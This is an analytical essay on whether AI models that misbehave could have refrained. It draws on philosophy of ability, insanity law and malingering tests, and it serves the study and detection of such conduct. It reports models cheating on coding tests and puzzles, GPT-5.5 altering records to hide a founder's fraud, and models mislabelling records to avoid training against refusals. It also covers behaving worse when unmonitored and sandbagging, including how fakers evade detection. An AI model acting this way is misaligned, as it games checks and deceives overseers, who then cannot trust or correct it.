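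A better reply is to assume the model will try to cause harm and test whether the safeguards stop it. Redwood Research describes a study in which people playing the attacker prompted a model to hide flaws in software while a monitoring system checked for them. The researchers then estimated how many flaws would get through in real use. If that number is low enough when the model is doing its best to cause harm, the developer can use the model without knowing whether it would ever try.

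This approach can be wasteful, because it puts a well-meaning model under the same restrictions as a hostile one. It also brings back the problem of sandbagging. If a model held back when testers directed it to attack the safeguards, they would look stronger than they are.

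## Is there a fact about whether a model could have refrained?

An evaluator who sets motive aside loses nothing if the model had no motive. One reader of Aditya and Gerson's investigations suspected this was true of Kimi K2 Thinking, which cheated in the secret-number task. Kimi usually defended its solution when questioned right after the task, but never when it read the record as an outsider. The reader argued that someone making excuses for himself would be a little too lenient, whereas Kimi reversed its verdict completely. On this view, each setting brings out a different pattern of reasoning, and there is no further fact about what Kimi really thought of the cheating.

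Whether Kimi cheated also depended heavily on how it began its reasoning. It cheated in about 80% of the runs where it started by discussing the constraints and how the test worked, but in almost none of those where it started on the puzzle itself. The runs diverged before Kimi took any action, apparently by chance. If the first few paragraphs of reasoning determine whether Kimi cheats, the motive may belong to some of its runs and not to the model as a whole.

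Model forensics researchers concede part of this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports Jack Lindsey's worry that a model may be "split-brained." The model might hold a belief while processing one word but not another, or one part of the network might drive an act while another registers disapproval. The post also says that when a model makes its work look more successful than it was, deciding from a single run whether it was misaligned or just incapable is very difficult and "maybe undefined." It suggests looking instead at how the behaviour changes with task difficulty, the level of oversight and what the model stands to gain.

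Many runs together can show a pattern that no single run does. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 the chance to reveal in a funding email that a company's product was used to surveil an ethnic minority, and varied who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed this to the company's board in 88% of runs, to investors in 65% and to a prospective buyer in 56%, but to a reporter in only 29%, a regulator in 23% and a landlord in 11%. A general wish to expose wrongdoing should have made disclosure to the regulator more likely. Kimi seems mostly to have wanted to protect people who might lose money through not knowing. So even if the sceptics are right that some single runs contain no definite motive, models may still have stable motives.

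### The danger of striking transcripts

A second doubt is about how researchers came to believe in these motives. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird." She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and the bird separately.

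The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that begged repeatedly for an orange. A simpler explanation for most of what the apes had done was that they signed more or less at random until they got a treat.

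Summerfield and his colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming. Researchers publish alarming transcripts, sometimes from scenarios that tell the model to achieve its goal at all costs, and often without a control condition or a mundane alternative explanation. In one set of experiments, models changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. Some researchers took these omissions as an attempt to deceive, but they could equally mean that written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes.

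The criticism is fair for much of the work it covers, which dates from before the middle of 2025. Investigators have since adopted some of the remedies. Aditya and Gerson used edited scenes as control conditions and tested mundane explanations, such as a misread form. Lynch and colleagues reported how often each failure recurred and published the transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that a transcript alone is weak evidence, though it does not deny that models may scheme. The same argument applies to transcripts in which a model seems to struggle against an urge.

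### Errors that follow no pattern

Hägele and colleagues turned the suspicion that failing models are often just erratic into something measurable. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the amount by which its answers scatter around that average. The measure they call error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

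error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as a model with a fixed wrong goal might. A score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question, errors were more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate. When asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

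Incoherence is therefore a serious alternative to both "could not" and "would not" as an explanation. If a model deletes its monitoring code in one run and does something different and harmless in the next 99, it may have been neither unable to refrain nor following a plan.

The measure captures consistency, however, and a motive can produce inconsistent behaviour. Suppose a model refrains from a harmful act in a share *p* of its runs and commits it in the rest. With the squared-error version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues use for coding tasks, the error is 1 − *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the type checker in 13% of runs, so its score is 0.87. By this arithmetic its misconduct was mostly noise, yet the misconduct became steadily rarer as the researchers left fewer errors to fix.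 Any act that a model commits in fewer than half of its runs will score as mostly incoherent, even if the model has the same reason every time.

### "It would have if it had tried"

Even if we found a stable motive, we would still not know whether the model could have resisted it. Philosophers have disputed for more than a century what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that it means the person would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. The idea is attractive because it allows an act to be both caused and avoidable, which Morse also thinks is possible.

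J. L. Austin objected in 1956 with the case of a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses. The golfer may still be right to say that he could have holed it, because he holes such putts nearly every time. Ability therefore doesn't guarantee success on each attempt, and one failure is poor evidence of inability.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is more damaging. He imagined that he was offered a bowl of red sweets but had a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but the horror prevents him from choosing to. He therefore meets Moore's condition even though he can't take a sweet. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) call this the problem of volitional incapacity. They argue that dismissing the intuition behind it as a mistake either fails to solve the problem or exposes the theory to other counterexamples. Later theories treat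 an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break. According to Vetter and Jaster's *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), these theories face some of the same difficulties.

Lehrer's case closely resembles the one the legal control test is meant to cover. The patient who undresses and washes outside her house would stay dressed if she chose to, but her illness is supposed to prevent that choice.

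In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described compulsion using an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict is content with the desire, and a "wanton" has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt's account describes what it is like to act against one's own will, but it leaves open how hard the unwilling addict could have resisted.

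It is also hard to apply to models. A network in which one part drives an act and another registers disapproval looks a little like the unwilling addict, but disapproving of an act is different from wanting not to act on the urge behind it. A model's judgement may also depend on how someone asks. Kimi approved of its cheating when asked as a participant and condemned it when asked as an outsider, so an investigator would first have to decide which verdict was Kimi's own.

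### Incentives and reasons

Timothy Duggan and Bernard Gert proposed a more practical test in the 1960s. They asked whether strong enough incentives would change a person's choice. A man who keeps washing his hands even when offered a fortune to stop or threatened with prison for continuing lacks the ability to choose otherwise. He has that ability if ordinary incentives are enough to make him stop.

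Lynch and colleagues ran something close to this test, though for another purpose. They gave models records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The right label was "non-compliant." In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use records with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the researchers changed the prompt so that records labelled "compliant" would be the bad examples, its error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

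The records and the labelling rule were identical in both versions, so these models could evidently give the right label. Random errors would not have varied with the consequences in this way. Loose wording contributed to the errors, since some models reasoned that refusing a bad instruction meant complying with a higher rule. A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Under the original wording, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls even when the researchers offered it an official way to decline. The researchers had chosen records that touched on values Claude models tend to defend, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often models mislabel in general.

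John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a more demanding theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask how the process that actually produced the act would respond to other reasons. The process must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern. But it needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible case, because Fischer and Ravizza think that a process able to react to one such reason can react to any.

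Alfred Mele answered with the example of a man so afraid of open spaces that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if his house caught fire. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the fact that he would run from a fire shows that he could have gone to the wedding. That is hard to believe, because a very strong reason can move someone whom ordinary reasons cannot. The Michigan Court of Appeals had a similar difficulty in mind when it gave little weight to a defendant's restraint in front of a policeman.

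### What it is for a model to be capable

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the "if it had tried" theory to AI. They define a model as able to do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. They use "trying" as shorthand for being aimed this way and take no position on whether models have a will.

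They also propose testing what an output is aimed at by checking whether it changes when the content of the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct sum, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. An evaluator should discard such outputs before counting successes and failures.

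The definition handles Austin's golfer well because it requires reliable success, not success every time. But it still faces a form of Lehrer's problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest adding that some suitable action must be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce that action.

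Harding and Sharadin write about skills, and their suggestion has an awkward result when applied to refraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the training run alone in only 1 of 20 simulations, so by their suggestion it was barely able to refrain. A model that sabotaged the run every time would count as unable to refrain, however carefully it had planned the sabotage, so a more settled bad intention would give a model a better excuse.

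Relying on how often a model refrains can mislead in the other direction too. If a model does harm in half of its runs, its refraining in the other half may be chance, like a tossed coin coming up tails. The philosopher Mandelkern describes the underlying conflict. Doing something seems to prove that one is able to do it, but ability also seems to require control, and a fluke involves none. Much of the variation between a model's runs comes from the random choice of words, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a background condition rather than part of the model. An operator can usually switch this randomness off, and it would be strange if doing so took away the model's ability to refrain.

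What changes a model's rate of misconduct is better evidence of whether it could have refrained than the rate itself. The model has some control over an act if good reasons to refrain make the act rarer and irrelevant changes do not affect how often it happens. If only chance affects the rate, an occasional run without misconduct is very little evidence of control.

### Three cases

Kimi K2 Thinking stopped copying practice answers into its prompt once it had to note the risk after each turn. On the simplest theory, Kimi could have refrained all along, because it did so as soon as it attended to the problem. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the answer depends on whether the note left the original process in place. The note may have drawn Kimi's attention to a reason that its usual process could already respond to. But the note also added a step of reflection, and the improvement may have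 depended on that step. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no general rule for deciding when two processes are the same.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is a clearer case of selective restraint. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, it often cheated egregiously at puzzles, and changing the prompt seldom stopped it. The vast majority of the cheating disappeared when the researchers had it play against a human opponent, so inability to play by the rules is a poor explanation. Gemini may have treated puzzles as problems to solve by any means when there was no other person whose game the cheating would spoil. The post describes the change as mildly reassuring and says that continued cheating against a person would have been more worrying.

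By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, a single effective reason is enough to show that Gemini could have obeyed its instructions in the puzzles too. Someone persuaded by Mele's example would reply that the opponent may be like the house fire, a reason strong enough to change Gemini's behavior when an ordinary instruction is not. That reply is weaker for Gemini than for the man afraid to go out, because nothing suggests that playing fair was difficult for Gemini.

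GPT-5.5 altered or created company records that could hide the evidence against the founder in 13 of 20 runs of the fraud simulation. In one run, it refused to send the misleading notice. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and then leaked what it knew to the lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. These differences between runs could be luck, but the model's behaviour also varied within a single run. After deleting the $35,000 line, it refused to rewrite the board minutes to imply approval of the payment, even though it had the same files and the same founder was asking.

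The refusal is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could have turned down a request from this founder. It is weaker evidence about the spreadsheet line, because the founder had described that line as left over from a planning exercise, and inventing a board's approval is more obviously wrong. GPT-5.5 may have been able to refrain but not have put the facts together. In that case it failed to understand the situation, and whether it could have refrained is the wrong question.

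### When correct reasoning doesn't reach the action

A model that states the right answer and then acts against it looks like the best candidate for knowing without control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for gaps between what a model states and what it does, in a discussion of how models reason about other people's beliefs. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unless something prompts it to, or it may have the right information but not connect it to its choice of action.

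Whether the model could have refrained depends on which explanation is right. If it lacks the capacity, it could not have done better. If it needs prompting, it could have done better with the kind of reminder that worked on Kimi. If what it knows isn't connected to what it does, reminders may do nothing, and the model would have to change before it could act on its knowledge.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a possible missing connection between the information inside Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and the answers it gives. The model had to spot dangers in medical cases written by doctors. A classifier reading its internal activity separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangers. The paper presents the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowing and doing. Subtracting the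 figures doesn't measure that gap, because the first is the chance that the classifier ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, and the second is the share of dangers caught. A classifier may also pick up information that the model never uses. Still, the paper's attempts to correct the errors by changing the model's internal activity failed, as one would expect if the information had little influence on the answers.

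The maze experiments point partly to missing prompts and partly to missing connections. gpt-oss-20b acted more consistently with its apparent beliefs after reasoning in writing, so some of what it knew could affect its moves once it had the chance to reason. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. On average, the model gave the move it would eventually make a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. It changed its preferred move six times on average and typically settled on one about halfway through.

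When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

These results suggest that whether a model could have acted differently depends on which point in its reasoning one examines. At the start, gpt-oss-20b could easily have gone another way, and near the end it very rarely did. Courts ask about the moment of the crime, but for a model that reasons before acting, the moment just before it acts may be the wrong one to examine, because the text it has already written has largely settled what it will do.

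### Making a model believe that nobody is watching

The policeman question asks whether a defendant would have offended with an officer beside him. AI research has a close counterpart, in which evaluators can change whether a model believes that anyone is overseeing it. Telling a model that monitoring is off may not work, because it may suspect a trap. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, therefore trained models on invented documents that made the claim credible, for instance by describing a technical fault that had turned monitoring off.

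They measure an "oversight gap," the rate of misconduct when the prompt says monitoring is off minus the rate when monitoring appears to be on. If training the model to hold the false belief widens the gap, they take this as evidence that the model had been hiding a tendency to misbehave. The table gives misconduct rates before and after this training.

| Test | Model | Monitoring said to be off | Monitoring apparently on |
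|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a product's drawbacks from a customer | Kimi K2.6 | 11% → 90% | Little change |
| Cheating on code tests, one of which is wrong | DeepSeek V3.1 | 16% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
| Cheating on code tests that accept only one of several valid answers | Kimi K2.6 | 39% → 100% | 3% → 32% |

DeepSeek did not cheat in any of its 100 attempts under monitoring. By Duggan and Gert's test, it could plainly refrain, and it cheated when it thought it could get away with it. In a further test, documents that supported a different claim from the one in the prompt made little difference, so the training had not simply made the models behave worse in general.

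The parallel with the policeman fails in several places. Courts ask about the policeman to find out whether a defendant had self-control, while Haroen and colleagues use oversight to expose a hidden tendency. A court also imagines the same man in two situations, whereas training changes the model and, on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting, produces a second one. Training may also change more than the intended belief. Among DeepSeek's responses that accepted the claim about monitoring, cheating rose from 33% to 67% after training, so accepting the claim cannot explain the whole increase. The models may have come to believe the claim more firmly, or the training may have made them more inclined to cheat.

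The last row of the table shows how this could mislead an investigator. After training, Kimi cheated in 32% of attempts even when it appeared to be monitored. In court, offending in front of an officer is strong evidence that the defendant lost control, but here the more likely cause is that the training had made Kimi less sensitive to monitoring.

The models in the table had also been told to behave as they did. Haroen and colleagues had tried 13 models and found none that reliably hid misconduct from overseers without being told to. They therefore gave Kimi and DeepSeek a secret goal and told them to pursue it only when nobody was watching, so the two models were following instructions when they held back under monitoring. A third model, which Redwood Research had trained to seek reward, needed no such instruction and also showed a wider gap after the training. The method can therefore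 reveal a tendency that researchers have put into a model. If it finds nothing in another model, that model may be harmless, or the invented documents may have failed to convince it.

### What would settle the question

Experiments could test part of the dispute. The reader who doubted Kimi's motives suggested asking it to judge cheating by "a model like you" or by another copy of itself. A gradual change in its verdicts would suggest that it is lenient towards itself, while a sudden jump would support the idea of separate patterns of reasoning. A motive found in one set of scenes should also predict what a model does in new ones. If these predictions regularly failed, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

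Tests of whether a model could have refrained need to be checked on models for which the answer is known. Researchers could train one model to break a rule out of habit, whatever the incentives, and another to break it only when it gains something by doing so, then adjust them until both break it equally often in ordinary use. Investigators who didn't know which was which would then vary the incentives to try to tell them apart. If they failed, their verdicts on naturally occurring cases would deserve little trust. They could also rerun each model from several points in its reasoning to find out when a different outcome stopped being likely.

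No experiment can settle how strong a reason a model must ignore before we should call it unable to respond. Fischer and Ravizza require only that at least one reason would change its behavior, and Gemini 3.5 Flash meets that standard because it stopped cheating when its opponent was human. Anyone who requires a model to respond to ordinary reasons would also need to know whether other things stop it, such as a small penalty for cheating or an AI opponent.

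## Do test scores show deliberate failure?

An evaluator can sometimes tell from the score alone that a failure was deliberate. Suppose a man claims that a car accident has destroyed his memory. A psychologist tests him a hundred times by showing him a drawing, then asking him to pick it out from a pair. If his memory has gone, he has to guess, and he will be right about half the time. If he is right only 30 times, the best explanation is that he recognised the drawings and kept choosing the other one, because guessing would very rarely produce a score that low.

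Clinicians have reasoned this way since the 1970s. AI researchers have recently tried the same idea on language models because it requires only the model's answers.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Someone who guesses on *n* questions with *k* options each gets *n/k* right on average, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × 1/*k* × (1 − 1/*k*)). On 100 two-choice questions, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 35 is three standard deviations below the average, and a guesser would score 35 or lower about once in 500 attempts.

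The method works only if a guesser is very unlikely to get every question wrong. On 20 ten-choice questions, a guesser averages 2 right answers and has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the 20th power) of getting none. Even a score of zero on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model failed deliberately.

| Test | Average from guessing | Standard deviation | A low score | Probability of that score or lower |
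|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, two options | 50 | 5 | 35 | 0.002 |
| 24 questions, two options | 12 | 2.4 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 20 questions, ten options | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 500 questions, ten options | 50 | 6.7 | 29 | 0.0006 |

The arithmetic assumes that a person who doesn't know the answer can only guess. That is true when the options look equally likely to anyone who has forgotten the drawing, but it can be false in an exam, where a wrong option may look right. A student who half understands physics may choose such options repeatedly and score below chance without meaning to. An evaluator who tests a model on exam questions therefore has to rule this out, for instance by showing that the model does well on the same questions under ordinary instructions.

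Many tests of dangerous abilities have no useful guessing level. A model that guesses at a hacking challenge will almost always fail, so no score could be suspiciously low.

### How clinicians use the idea

By 1975, clinicians had tried the method on people who claimed to be deaf (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). The examiner plays a sound in half of the trials and asks after every trial whether there was one. A person faking deafness tends to give fewer correct answers than guessing would produce.

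A 1989 report describes a patient whose doctors suspected him of faking. He had to remember a five-digit number and pick it out from two after a delay of 5, 10 or 15 seconds, with 24 trials at each delay. A five-year-old child did better than chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after the shortest delay and below chance after the longer ones. He had apparently judged how hard each part looked and failed more often where he thought an injured person would.

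Psychologists use easy tests, called symptom validity tests, to find out whether someone is faking poor results. The best known is the Test of Memory Malingering, in which patients have to recognise drawings they have seen before.

In 1999, Slick, Sherman and Iverson built this kind of evidence into criteria for malingering that became the most widely accepted in the field. They graded cases as definite, probable or possible, and a score significantly below chance on a two-choice test put a case in the "definite" group. The same three psychologists replaced the criteria in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020). They now ask for four things:

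- The person stands to gain something by appearing impaired, such as a payout or a lighter sentence.
- The examination itself produces evidence of faking, from tests or from behaviour. A patient might stutter throughout the interview and then speak normally to the receptionist.
- The claimed problems clash with medical knowledge, with records or with what a reliable witness reports.
- No other condition fully explains the behaviour.

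Sherman and colleagues dropped the "definite" grade partly because research had shown that many malingerers, perhaps most, never score below chance. They also point out that a below-chance score proves deception but not malingering, because people with factitious disorder also fake symptoms deliberately, but out of a need to be ill rather than for outside gain. The score can therefore show that someone failed deliberately without showing why. The same would be true of a model that scored below chance because its prompt told it to.

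The fourth condition excludes people with a severe disorder that greatly reduces their "capacity to appreciate laws or mores against malingering" or leaves them unable to conform their behaviour to those standards. This closely resembles the American Law Institute's test of insanity. An examiner who has shown that a patient failed on purpose may still have to ask whether the patient could appreciate that this was wrong and could refrain from it.

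### Why most fakers don't score below chance

In laboratory studies, two-choice tests catch only 40–60% of people told to fake, while clearing about 95% of honest people. Orthey and colleagues attribute the misses to the fakers' strategies. About 40% of fakers mainly avoid the right answers. Another 45–50% suspect that this would give them away and mix right and wrong answers, so they score roughly as if they were guessing.

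Real defendants show a similar pattern. *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings* (Denney, 2008) reports on 105 American defendants who took neuropsychological tests. By the 1999 criteria, 54% were malingering, but only 22% had scored below chance. Relying on below-chance scores alone would have missed about three in five of the malingerers.

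Many fakers score far above chance because they want to look injured but not helpless. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008) gave a 100-item two-choice test to 33 patients with head injuries, most of them severe, and to healthy volunteers. The patients averaged 98 right answers. Volunteers who faked memory impairment without coaching averaged 88, well above the 50 expected from guessing.

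Those fakers still stood out because real patients find the test so easy. Clinicians therefore mostly base pass marks on genuine patients' scores. The pass mark is 82.5% on the Word Memory Test, in which people pick out words they have studied, according to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*. A person who scores 75% fails, despite doing much better than chance.

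But a failing score of this kind is weaker evidence than one below chance. It shows that a person did worse than patients usually do, which exhaustion or distraction could also cause. Denney describes a scheme that accounts for this by classifying people by both what they want and how hard they try. Someone who makes little effort is careless if he wants to do well, and may answer without regard to the questions if he wants to do badly. Only a person who wants to do badly and works at it will keep avoiding the right answers.

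*Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) proposes catching more fakers by counting a score as below chance if guessing would produce one that low or lower up to 20% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. On 100 two-choice questions, this raises the limit from 41 right answers to 45. The higher limit also makes it more likely that a test-taker who is guessing will be mistaken for a faker. Few patients are really reduced to guessing, but language models often are, so the change would be much riskier for them.

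### Coaching and the use of several tests

Fakers do better when someone tells them how the tests work. Rüsseler and colleagues told one group of volunteers that tests which look easy probably are, and advised them to perform consistently and not do too badly. This group averaged 94, four points below the real patients. Telling volunteers about the symptoms of brain injury didn't help, and that group averaged 85. Overall, the test caught 67–88% of fakers, but only with a pass mark that 27% of real patients also missed.

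Such coaching also happens outside laboratories. Rüsseler and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should inform clients about psychological tests. The public text used to train a language model may include the same advice, along with research on how to catch models that sandbag.

Clinicians respond by giving several tests. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests among 1,032 people with claimed injuries or chronic pain. Several tests together produced more below-chance results than one alone. The Test of Memory Malingering produced fewer below-chance results than the other two tests, and the harder-looking sections of those two produced more than the easier-looking ones. Like the patient with the five-digit number, people seem to fail most blatantly where they expect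 failure to be believable.

An honest patient who takes more tests is also more likely to fail at least one. Suppose that each test wrongly fails 10% of honest patients and that the results are independent. An honest patient who takes two tests has a 1% chance of failing both. If he takes seven, he has a 52% chance of failing at least one and a 15% chance of failing at least two. Under the 2020 criteria, a single failed test therefore doesn't count unless the score is significantly below chance, and examiners should compare the number of failures with the number of tests. Sherman and colleagues cite studies of real patients in which two or more failures were rarer than in this calculation, but psychologists still argue about how large the risk is.

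Orthey and colleagues looked for ways to catch people who deliberately mix right and wrong answers. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness on a test that had them pick the green square from a red and a green one 100 times. They studied 73 students who tried to answer at random. The scores alone could not distinguish these students from computer-simulated guessers. But people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. The number of switches identified the faker in 69% of pairs of one faker and one simulated guesser.

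For another group, the researchers made some squares fainter, which would make no difference to someone who couldn't tell the colours apart. About 28% of the students in this group let the faintness affect their answers, compared with 5% of the guessers. The students were healthy volunteers and the guessers were simulated, so the figures may not hold in a clinic, but they show that the pattern of answers can contain evidence of faking when the total score does not.

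### Telling small language models to fail

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the clinicians' method on three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-choice questions in each of four subjects, under each of four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason in writing first.

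One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Cacioli decided in advance that the method was worth pursuing only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the guessing level of 10% under this instruction. That meant getting no more than 29 of the 500 questions right. None of the 12 scored that low, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

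Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. In every subject, more than 60% of their answers were the same as before. Llama did change its behaviour, and its score in economics dropped from 49% to 30%. It did this mainly by choosing letters near the middle of the list. It chose E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, although under ordinary instructions it had spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters.

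A habit like this pulls a score towards chance but not below it, because a model that always answers E is still right whenever the answer is E. On physics questions where the answer was E, Llama scored 33 percentage points higher when told to fail than when told to answer normally. Llama behaved most like Denney's examinees who answer without regard to the questions.

Another instruction was to pick the option the models thought least likely to be correct. Qwen's score then fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in two subjects, while Llama's never fell below 10%. Each test had only about 167 questions, so only four of the eight Qwen and Phi scores are low enough to meet the study's strict standard, though the overall drop is clear. Qwen and Phi therefore knew enough to avoid the right answers, but did so only when told how.

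Cacioli concludes that the models did not take "deliberately underperform" to mean finding the right answer and avoiding it. Llama may have lacked the skill to do this, since it would have had to identify the right answer and choose another before writing a single letter.

### Moving the options

The options always appeared in the same order, so Llama might have drifted towards E and F only because the wrong answers there were plausible. Cacioli checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) by moving each question's options along by a random number of places, with those at the end returning to the start. Llama should keep choosing the same letters after the move if it favoured those letters, but follow the answers to their new places if it favoured the answers themselves.

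The test planned in advance had no clear result. After the options were moved, Llama chose the same letter as before for 37.3% of the questions and the same answer for 19.7%, but the plan required more than 50% to conclude that it favoured letters. The overall pattern was much clearer. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the move and 49.9% after it, and the shares for F and G also hardly changed. Under ordinary instructions, its choices did not cluster this way before or after the move.

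Llama's knowledge still affected its answers. After the move, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If Llama had ignored the content, it would have been right only about half the time at E, since it chose E for about half of all questions. It also chose F and G much more often when they were correct than it did overall. Clinicians look for the opposite pattern in a faker, a tendency to avoid the right answer.

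Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for answers bunching on a few letters. The usual measure is entropy, scaled here so that 1 means a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 means it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to fail. The measure takes little computation and needs only the model's answers, but the evidence comes from one model following one very explicit prompt. Other stressful prompts might cause the same bunching in a model that is trying its best. The bunching was also weaker in the first study, where E made up 32% of answers, even though the model and questions were the same.

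### Answers that don't fit together

A suspicious pattern can also appear in which questions a model gets right. People who take an honest test usually do better on its easy questions than on its hard ones, while Orthey and colleagues describe fakers who did worse than chance on easy questions and close to chance on hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, makes this comparison precise. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) use in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the probability of passing a question is

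P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model whose ability is one unit below it passes 12%. Once researchers have estimated these numbers from many models, they can calculate how unlikely any one model's pattern of passes and failures is.

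Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this to 196 harmful requests, where a model passes by refusing. They told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models faked good behaviour, and their scores went up. The researchers call this sandbagging, but it differs from hiding an ability.

Some models had to be extra cautious about everything. Others had to be extra cautious only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the alarm so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

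| When the model faked caution | Flagged by its pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

A model that is more cautious in only one area gives inconsistent answers. It refuses requests that few models refuse, yet complies elsewhere with requests that most models refuse. A model that is more cautious about everything looks much like a genuinely cautious model. To catch this second type, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's estimated tendency to refuse with an earlier estimate for the same model. Together, this comparison and the check for inconsistent answers flagged 94–97% of the faking models in each group.

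The same reasoning should apply to hidden abilities, though this study doesn't test it. A model that hid only its knowledge of viruses would show a mismatch, failing easy questions about them while passing hard chemistry questions. But a model whose developer had left virology out of its training would show the same mismatch without faking. The comparison with an earlier estimate has a similar weakness because it works only if the model wasn't already faking when that estimate was made. These models were also following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly.

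### Reading the order of the scores

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, ask whether the order of a model's scores could reveal that it is failing deliberately. A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choices between actions with uncertain payoffs. In this version, an agent takes a test of 50 rounds and tries to earn as many points as possible. It earns between 0 and 90 points in each round, with more points for more dangerous responses. The evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a limit. Otherwise, they release it, and it can act freely for a further period.

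Such an agent does best by holding back. If the limit is generous, it starts with its most dangerous action and becomes careful later, but under a strict limit it has to be careful almost from the beginning.

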